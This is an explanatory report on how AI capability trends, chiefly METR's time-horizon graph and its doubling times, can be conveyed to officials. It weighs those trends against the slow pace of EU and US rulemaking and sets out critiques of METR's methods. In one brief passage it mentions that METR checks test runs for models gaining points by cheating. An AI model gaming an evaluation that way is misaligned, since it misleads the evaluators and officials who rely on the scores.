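# Communicating trends in AI capability, rather than single-model test results, to government officials

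## Single-model results, trends, and how long rules take to make

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as write working software or answer examination questions in biology. AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes all run such tests, and legislators and regulators rely on them because few officials can judge a model for themselves. An evaluation usually produces a score for one model at one date. Some evaluators now also tell officials how fast an ability is improving, most often as the number of months it takes to double. They do so because companies release new models every few weeks or months, while a law takes years to write and more years to apply.

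### What one result reports, and how it ages

A single-model test result is a snapshot of one model at one date, and it also depends on the software and tasks used in the test. METR, a non-profit research organisation, tests how well models complete long tasks on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Staff connect the model to a scaffold (software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and tune the set-up on a few practice tasks. They then run the model six times on each task of a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and look for runs in which the model gained its points by cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved its tests to different software, two of the five models it compared scored measurably lower, though the models had not changed.

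The bigger problem is that the next model can quickly make a result out of date. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes one such case. Early in 2026, the leading model on METR's tests had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning that it succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer that long. The forecaster's middle guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. About a month after the forecast, METR estimated a time horizon of roughly 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader. The forecaster did not take that number literally, but if correct, it meant that more than half of the doublings forecast for the whole year had already happened.

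Published research lags further behind. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models, and compared the models in them with the best public model at the time of each test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score, explained below), about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. It was only 3.52 points among the 746 scored papers that stated their test dates, so errors in estimating the other dates may explain part of the overall gap. The wording of abstracts is a bigger problem for officials, because an estimated 52.5% draw a conclusion about "AI" in general when the paper tested particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the tests, so they cannot tell how many of those conclusions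 a current model would overturn.

### Trends, and tests that wear out

A capability trend, or trajectory, is how results on a comparable test change across successive models. Evaluators report it mainly as a doubling time or a threshold crossing. A doubling time is how long a measured quantity takes to double. A threshold crossing is the first time any model reaches a level of performance fixed in advance, which gives officials a date rather than a rate.

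Both forms need a test that can still distinguish between models as they improve, and most tests don't stay useful in this way. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how models solve the easy items first, leaving fewer items that can show which model is better. The test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it and their scores no longer distinguish them.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses an index, $\exp(-R^2)$, to measure how saturated a test is, from 0 to 1. $R$ is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical error expected in that gap. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the index is about 0.93, and the top of the ranking is mostly noise. If the fifth-best model scores 75%, the index is about 0.03. Of 60 widely used language-model tests, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

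The 29 saturated tests have not necessarily all been solved, because the index also rises when the leading models bunch together at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Being new does little to protect a test from saturation. Of the tests less than two years old, 42.9% already counted as saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret did not visibly help either, though only four of the 60 tests had secret questions. METR's own tests have the same problem, and in May 2026 METR added a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

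One way round saturation is to chain many tests together into a capability index, a single score that combines them statistically. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out its central equation:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark (standard test) $b$, $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply that benchmark separates models, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With $\alpha_b$ set to 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%. Fitting the equation to many models and benchmarks at once puts every model on one scale, including models that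 never took the same test.

The drawback is that the units mean nothing outside the index. Lewis points out that Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, only because it changed the scale. "The ECI has doubled" is therefore a meaningless statement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that Epoch can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to anything outside them, but that this also makes the index harder to interpret. Time horizons are at least measured in hours of human work, so it makes sense to ask how long they take to double.

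### How long rules take

By comparison, the European Union's AI Act took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council, where the member governments sit, settled its position in December 2022 and reached a deal with the European Parliament a year later, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Almost nothing in the act applied yet on that date.

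The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the stages in which the duties take effect. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025. Duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, applied from 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to start then too, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products a year later. In June 2026 the EU postponed both, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. The rules for high-risk systems inside products will therefore start to apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed them.

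The postponement happened mainly because technical standards were late and guidance was missing, and it had little to do with model capabilities. The amending law took about nine months from proposal to publication. That was fast by EU standards, and the Future of Privacy Forum calls it swift.

In the United States, Congress passes laws, and federal agencies write binding rules that supply much of the detail. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, followed 16 rules from initiation to final text and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies or all rules. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* gives a long-run average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, rising to 3.8 years for those finished in 2016. The Cato Institute's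 *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months, which includes some rules issued with no waiting period. It attributes the long delays to particular agencies, such as the workplace-safety agency, whose four rules in the sample took a decade on average. The most precise estimate these figures allow is roughly one to four years, and sometimes much longer.

### The arithmetic of doubling

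If a quantity doubles every $d$ months, then over $T$ months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{T/d}$$

because $T/d$ is the number of doublings that fit into the period. The table applies this to the lengths of time just described, for three doubling times.

| Months | What takes about that long | d = 7 months | d = 4.2 months | d = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | The 2026 amendment of the AI Act | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
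| 13 | A US federal rule, on the lowest estimate | 3.6 | 8.5 | 12 |
| 24 | Two years, for reference | 11 | 52 | 102 |
| 39 | The AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 48 | 620 | 1,800 |
| 48 | A US federal rule, on the GAO average | 116 | 2,800 | 10,300 |

All three doubling times are realistic values for METR's time horizon. Seven months is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025. The middle value is close to the 131 days, or 4.3 months, that METR fitted in January 2026 to models released since 2023. The shortest corresponds to METR's figure of 109 days for models released since 2024 on an older set of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* converts such figures to yearly growth, which is about 3.3 times for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 times for the newer pace.

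Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal amounts, so if a quantity grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten doublings, the last doubling takes up half the height of the chart and the early ones look almost flat. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so every doubling has the same height and exponential growth appears as a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, so a change of pace appears as a bend. Fox uses a logarithmic chart in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, to show that the trend seems to steepen in 2024.

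The table holds two lessons for anyone who briefs officials. A snapshot misinforms a slow process, even when the test behind it was excellent. Suppose a drafter sets a rule by what the best model can do today. On the slowest of the three trends, the measure has grown more than a hundredfold by the time an average rule in the GAO sample is final. (Parts of a law that don't rest on a level of capability, such as a ban on a particular use, need not age in this way.)

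Small errors in the doubling time $d$ also produce larger errors in projected growth. At $d = 4.2$ months, a 1% error in $d$ changes the growth factor by about 4% over 24 months and about 8% over 48 months. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies anywhere from 23-fold to 114-fold growth over two years.

An error in the starting level matters much less than an error in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty about human working times included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at $d = 4.2$ it moves any predicted date by five months, however far ahead the date lies. By contrast, a 10% error in $d$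 turns the 52-fold growth of the table into 37-fold or 82-fold after two years. Fox's advice that policymakers watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it is sound, but errors in the slope have a larger effect the further ahead one predicts.

### Three claims that sound alike

An evaluator can use a trend to tell an official how fast a measure has grown, how fast it will grow, or what the growth means in practice. Each claim needs its own evidence, but an evaluator can easily move from one to another in a single sentence about doubling.

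A claim about past growth is the safest kind because anyone with the data can check it, but it needs dates because the doubling time depends on the period measured. METR obtained doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 from nearly the same set of results. The doubling time also depends on the tasks used. On METR's older task set, it was 165 days since 2023.

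A forecast extends the fitted trend beyond the data and assumes that whatever drove the growth will keep driving it. METR fits an exponential because it matched the 2019–2025 results far better than a straight line did, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential, so the fit alone cannot rule out levelling off. One can therefore accept the past growth and still doubt the forecast. For example, *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts the faster pace as established but expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

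Fox's explainer has a typical extrapolation, which depends heavily on the trend continuing. If it does, the longest task a model can manage in 2028 will be one that takes a person a week, rising to a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Those dates fit a start at 12 hours in early 2026, a doubling time of seven months, and a year counted round the clock as 8,760 hours. Counting a year as 2,000 working hours moves the last date to mid-2030. Keeping the 8,760 hours but using the 3.5-month doubling time that Fox also mentions moves it to late 2028.

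Claims about what the growth means are the hardest to support. Lewis distinguishes between the measurement, the thing measured, and what people actually care about, which people tend to merge when they talk about AI progress. Running speed can be measured exactly, and faster runners tend to be better footballers, but a player who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football. Similarly, a higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, but METR had measured a doubling of task length, not of ability. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do any job with an eight-hour day, because its test tasks are mostly software work with clear criteria for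 success, and most jobs are messier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays that the central open question about the trend is whether gains on verifiable tasks, whose success a computer can check quickly, carry over to work that takes judgment.

Lewis concludes that AI capability has no good scale. This may matter less to a regulator than it seems. For a rule about attacks on computer networks, the regulator needs to know whether a model can carry out a given attack and when one first did. If a model crosses a threshold on a realistic test, that can show both, without anyone deciding what "twice as capable" means.

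## METR's graph of the length of tasks AI can do

METR first published the best-known graph of an AI capability trend in March 2025. Each point is a model. The horizontal axis shows the date a company announced the model, and the vertical axis, which is logarithmic, shows the model's time horizon on software and research tasks. GPT-2, from 2019, has a time horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has one of about an hour. The points between them lie close to a straight line. The popular claim that the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months comes from the slope of that line.

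Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built the graph in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because no ordinary benchmark could cover the whole period from GPT-2 to the models of 2025. Any test on which GPT-2 scores above zero is trivial for a 2025 model. The graph instead measures tasks by how long they take a person, which puts both models on one scale.

### The tasks and the people

METR used about 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, supplied 97 tasks that take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. GPT-3 scores zero on all of these, so METR wrote another 66 tasks that take between one and 30 seconds.

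One of the shortest tasks is to pick which of four file names is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting parts of a trading simulator so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours. A program grades every answer.

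METR measured how long people take to do the tasks using more than 800 timed attempts, which totaled 2,529 hours. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience did the longer tasks. They worked in the same software environment as the models, recorded their screens and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR staff did the very short tasks. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no timings.

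The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours ($\sqrt{1 \times 4}$), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The exception is RE-Bench, where every task counts as eight hours and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

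METR's task lengths exclude contractors' failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Kwa and colleagues left the failures out partly because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up and move on to an easier task. They acknowledge that this makes long tasks look shorter than they are, and ErnestScribbler later estimated that including the failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. The failures also give the contractors themselves a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours when measured the same way as the models, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, so a two-hour horizon doesn't show that a model has overtaken the professionals.

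### One curve per model

METR then ran each of 13 models about eight times on each task and marked each run as a pass or a fail. METR gave a task less weight the more similar tasks there were, so a family of 16 similar puzzles counts as four tasks. Pass rates fall steadily as tasks get longer. The logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for about 83% of the variation in average pass rates between tasks.

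For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the passes and fails:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the model's record. For a task as long as the horizon, the expression in the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, which is why $h$ is the 50% horizon.

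Suppose a model has $h = 60$ minutes and $\beta = 0.6$. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than an hour, so the bracket equals $0.6 \times (-2) = -1.2$, and the model should complete about $\sigma(-1.2) \approx 23\%$ of such tasks. Running the calculation backwards gives the 80% horizon. $\sigma(x)$ equals 0.8 when $x = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the task has to be $1.39/0.6 \approx 2.3$ doublings shorter than an hour, or about 12 minutes. The same model should complete 65% of half-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon.

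These are realistic numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.7. (METR's later notes use natural logarithms, which turn a $\beta$ of 0.6 into 0.87 without changing any result.)

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Retrying a failed task may therefore not help, because the model may be unable to do it.

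The formula also produces a 99% horizon, which is 18 seconds in the example, but nobody should use it. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, estimates in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the 50% one, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

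The curve also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

### One line through all the models

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the line rises by $b$ doublings a month, the doubling time is $1/b$ months. In the March 2025 paper, the estimated doubling time is 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published a version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, under a slightly different title, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Using a slightly different set of models, they estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240.

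The two ends of the graph provide a rough check of this. GPT-2 has a horizon of two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, has one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or 11.7 doublings, in about 74 months, which is one doubling every 6.3 months. The fitted line shows slightly slower growth because o3 lies above it.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's position because most of the errors are shared. If METR's contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice too long, so every point on the graph would be one doubling too high and the slope would stay the same. Contractors did take longer on a few real issues in METR's own code, where they needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' results fit the contractors' times, so a one-hour horizon means an hour for a capable newcomer,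 and perhaps only minutes for someone who knows the code well.

The argument fails if the error varies with task length, as it may have on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public software projects. The same method gives a doubling time of about 70 days there. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the people who estimated its task lengths underestimated the easiest tasks, which would make weak models look weaker than they were and the improvement since then look faster. METR's own tasks range from one second to 30 hours, so an error of this kind has much less effect on the slope.

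To test whether the trend also holds for messier work, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as limited resources or the need to coordinate with other people. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks, by about 8% for each extra point, but they improved just as quickly on them. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points from 2023 to 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner group. This is decent evidence that messiness lowers success rates without slowing improvement, at least up to a score of 8, though most professional work would probably score higher.

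The paper then extends the line to a horizon of one month, which it counts as 167 working hours. The first version projects that AI will reach this between late 2028 and early 2031, and the revised version has a central estimate of mid-2029. The ranges cover only noise in the data. Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty is about whether the trend will change and whether it applies to real work.

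### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026, METR replaced part of the test with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days, but this is less reassuring than it looks, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the earliest points on the graph could not change.

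The recent trend did get steeper, with METR's doubling time since 2024 falling from 109 days on the old tasks to 89 on the new ones. The models were largely the same, but the new tasks lowered the estimated task lengths for early models and raised them for later ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Comparing two models shows the effect. On the old tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5, released 29 months later, has one of 138 minutes. That is 4.7 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. On the new tasks, the horizons are 3.5 and 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. METR thinks the trend differs slightly because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 89-day figure therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks.

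I would not want an official to remember "89 days" at all.

The 89-day figure has no confidence interval, unlike METR's figure for models since 2023, and earlier figures for such short periods have been unstable. The first version of the 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 104 days for 2024 models alone, and the revised version gave 143. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on seven models. Still, recent progress is faster than the long-run trend in every version, so the speed-up is much better established than its size.

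On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software penalised steep curves, a common way to prevent extreme fits (regularisation), but the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the best models' horizons were too long. According to METR's modelling note of that month, the correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

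The same note tests how much other reasonable choices would change the result for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, with a horizon of about 12 hours:

- If the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would be nine hours. A better record gives a lower horizon here, because a few failures on very easy tasks are enough to flatten the whole curve.
- Without the tasks that are publicly available, the horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from high scores on a few RE-Bench problems.
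- Allowing for errors in the human times lowers it by roughly 25–40%, though the note treats this estimate as very uncertain. Four out of five of the researchers' guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true value, which leaves a lot of room for error.

Most of the alternatives give shorter horizons, and they affect the newest models most, so the recent trend may be a little too steep. But taking 40% off Opus 4.6's horizon would remove only about 0.7 of the roughly 7.7 doublings since the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which would make the doubling time about 10% longer.

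### Why the newest models are the hardest to place

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data, fits the curve again, and repeats this thousands of times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For a model in the middle of the test's range, the results stay close together because the test has many tasks both shorter and longer than its horizon. For a model near the top, some draws contain hardly any long tasks that it failed, and the curve then reaches 50% far beyond the longest task in the set.

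| Model | Task set | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Old | 5.4 min | 2.5 to 10.3 min | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Old | 56 min | 28 to 94 min | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | Old | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | New | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
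| Claude Opus 4.6 | New | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12.5 |

The long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 brought the interval for Opus 4.5 back to a normal width, but the improvement lasted less than a month. In February 2026 METR added Opus 4.6, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledges that even the expanded set is nearly saturated and that the method needs even longer tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

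Longer tasks are expensive to time because someone has to do them. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The results for the latest models, which officials care about most, therefore depend on the fewest tasks and the weakest human timings.

### What Kwa wants readers to remember

Kwa wrote the January note because he thinks many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. He considers the most important numbers to be the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date when a simple extension of that trend reaches a one-month horizon, which he gives as 2030. He considers the exact horizon of any particular model much less important.

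Kwa points out that horizons on the graph span several orders of magnitude, so an error that would ruin a comparison between two neighbouring models hardly changes the slope of the trend line. For example, he says it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. Calculated from the two ends of the graph alone, those values give doubling times of 5.4 and 6.7 months, so a sixfold error in one model's horizon changes the doubling time by about a quarter.

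Kwa acknowledges that this defence does not cover the recent speed-up. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, most of which nobody has timed, it could also be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Most of the note deals with misreadings:

- A time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. It measures the human labour that a task would take, and models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.
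- It is not precise. Kwa has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.
- It does not carry over to other kinds of work. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but for operating a computer by looking at the screen they are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa puts the coffee-making horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about two minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) took up the question because every task in the original study was software or research.
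- For some collections of tasks it may not work at all. On SWE-Lancer, a test made of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, although price ought to be a fair guide to hours of work. Kwa still doesn't know why.
- A 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that people can hand over all their tasks shorter than two hours. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more, especially if mistakes are hard to spot.
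- Twice the horizon is not twice the automation. Even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.
- Horizons of months or years have no clear meaning yet. People do most months-long projects together with others, and METR's tasks involve no collaboration.

Fox's explainer for policymakers describes the graph as showing the most complex tasks that models can complete half the time, but METR measured how long tasks take people, and a long task need not be complex. A briefing has to describe this measure correctly and also name the kind of task, the success rate and the period. An accurate description for an official would be: "The length of software and research tasks that the best AI models can complete about half the time doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and probably faster since 2024. Length means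 how long the tasks take skilled people, and all the tasks were self-contained and could be graded by a computer."

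## The dispute over METR's tasks, baselines and curve fitting

People now use METR's graph in political arguments. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* credits it with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. Critics have disputed nearly every step in the graph's construction, but their objections matter to an official in very different ways. Some imply that the level of the curve is wrong, so that every horizon is too long or too short. Others imply that the slope is wrong, and with it the doubling time. The rest concern how people interpret the measurements.

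### The human times

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark can't be fixed, mainly because of how METR timed people. For HCAST, METR recruited 140 people, mostly through its employees' professional networks, and got around three usable times per task. METR also paid by the hour, so slower workers earned more. The maintainers of METR's own code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors, so a "five-hour" task might take someone with the right expertise one hour.

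The argument that hourly pay encouraged contractors to work slowly is weaker than it sounds. A contractor who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on that task, and the fastest got a further bonus of the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task averaging four hours at $80 an hour, working an extra hour earns $80, while finishing first earns an extra $320. The extra hour is therefore worth it only if it lowers the chance of finishing first by less than 25 percentage points. With so few competitors per task, it isn't obvious that working slowly would earn more.

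The comparison with maintainers is better evidence that the level is too high, at least if "human" means an expert who knows the project. METR replies that its times describe a new hire or a freelancer.

If Witkin is right and every human time is five times too long, each point on the line moves down by $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ doublings. The slope stays the same, as it does with any error that all the tasks share. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 5 hours 20 minutes to 64 minutes, which matters a lot to anyone deciding what work to give it. With a doubling time of seven months, forecast dates move 16 months later.

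Witkin answers that the error probably varies with task length. A three-second task takes about three seconds whoever does it, but a specialist may finish a long task much faster. The table shows how this would affect the doubling time, calculated from the first and last models in each period.

| Overestimate at the later model's horizon, relative to the earlier model's | GPT-2 to o3 (74 months) | GPT-4 to GPT-5 (29 months, new tasks) |
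|---|---|---|
| Same factor at both | 6.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 2 times larger | 6.9 months | 5.9 months |
| 5 times larger | 7.9 months | 8.0 months |
| 18 times larger | 9.8 months | 16.4 months |

The last row is deliberately extreme, because it gives the maintainers their greatest advantage on long tasks and none on short ones. Even so, the six-year trend is still fairly fast exponential growth, because it covers almost 12 doublings and the error removes about four. Kwa made the same argument in the January note for METR (2026). But the recent trend covers only six doublings, and a fivefold error eliminates the speed-up.

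It is much less clear that the error runs in the direction Witkin claims. METR staff watched 50 recordings of contractors and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin correctly cites this as proof that the recorded times are inflated. But five minutes of reading doubles the length of a five-minute task and adds only about 1% to an eight-hour one, so correcting for it would shorten the short tasks most and make the slope steeper. Including the failed attempts that METR left out would also tend to make it steeper. ErnestScribbler names another possible bias that only METR has the data to test. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short by ordinary professional standards.

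Random error has the opposite effect. Some tasks may rank among the longest only because somebody guessed too high, so the longest recorded times are probably too long on average. METR (2026) estimated that this hardly affected the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5 but noticeably lengthened that of Opus 4.6, which makes the recent slope too steep. Because there are errors in both directions, Witkin's case leaves the recent slope uncertain but doesn't show whether it is too steep or too shallow.

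Witkin also correctly notes that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and expects the true intervals to be enormous. But when ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals for the horizons grew by only 14%. That calculation accounts for chance differences between the people METR hired, but it can't correct for having hired the wrong kind of people.

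### Contrived and public tasks

METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work. In the original study, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have presented that as its main result. On the paper's evidence, his objection applies to the level of capability METR reported but not to the rate of improvement, because models improved about as quickly on messier tasks as on cleaner ones.

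METR's use of tasks that a computer can grade could become an objection to the slope of its trend. Kwa concedes that AI companies can train models on anything a computer can grade. To write graded tasks that don't overstate the models' ability at all, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the companies do. If companies do more of this training each year, the gap between scores on such tasks and performance on other work could keep widening. METR's November 2026 update partly addressed this by adding tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR staff considered none of the designs useful.

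Some tasks were also public, so models may have seen the answers in training. Witkin could trace 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the benchmark. Eleven of the 35 consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks. This would affect the slope if newer models had seen more of the answers than older ones. METR later removed the tasks it had published, about 15% of the enlarged set, and most 50% horizons moved by only 5–10%. The large exception was Opus 4.6, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. This check doesn't cover tasks whose answers are elsewhere online.

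A stricter rerun of METR's analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, kept only the fully private HCAST tasks and the two smaller task sets. It gave a doubling time of roughly eight months, with much wider error bars. Without the two smaller sets, the 2024–2025 trend reached a one-month horizon anywhere between early 2026 and mid-2047. The private tasks are consistent with METR's trend but are too few to establish it on their own.

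Defenders of the graph often reply that other benchmarks show similar exponential growth. In the comments at Transformer, Witkin answers that those benchmarks have the same faults: many of their task lengths are guesses, their tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence if they can all be wrong for the same reason, but it still suggests that the trend isn't caused by errors peculiar to METR, such as its choice of contractors.

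### Too few tasks in the range that matters

In December 2025 another LessWrong post made the more easily checked objection that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, even though the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to nearly five during 2025. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because its failures on all six tasks between two and four hours pulled the fitted curve down. Most of those six tasks came from cybersecurity contests.

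METR had published a description of every HCAST task, so a company could train its models on similar problems, and passing just one or two more tasks could raise a model's measured time horizon a lot. The post doesn't accuse any company of doing this on purpose, but argues that companies train their models for cybersecurity and machine learning anyway.

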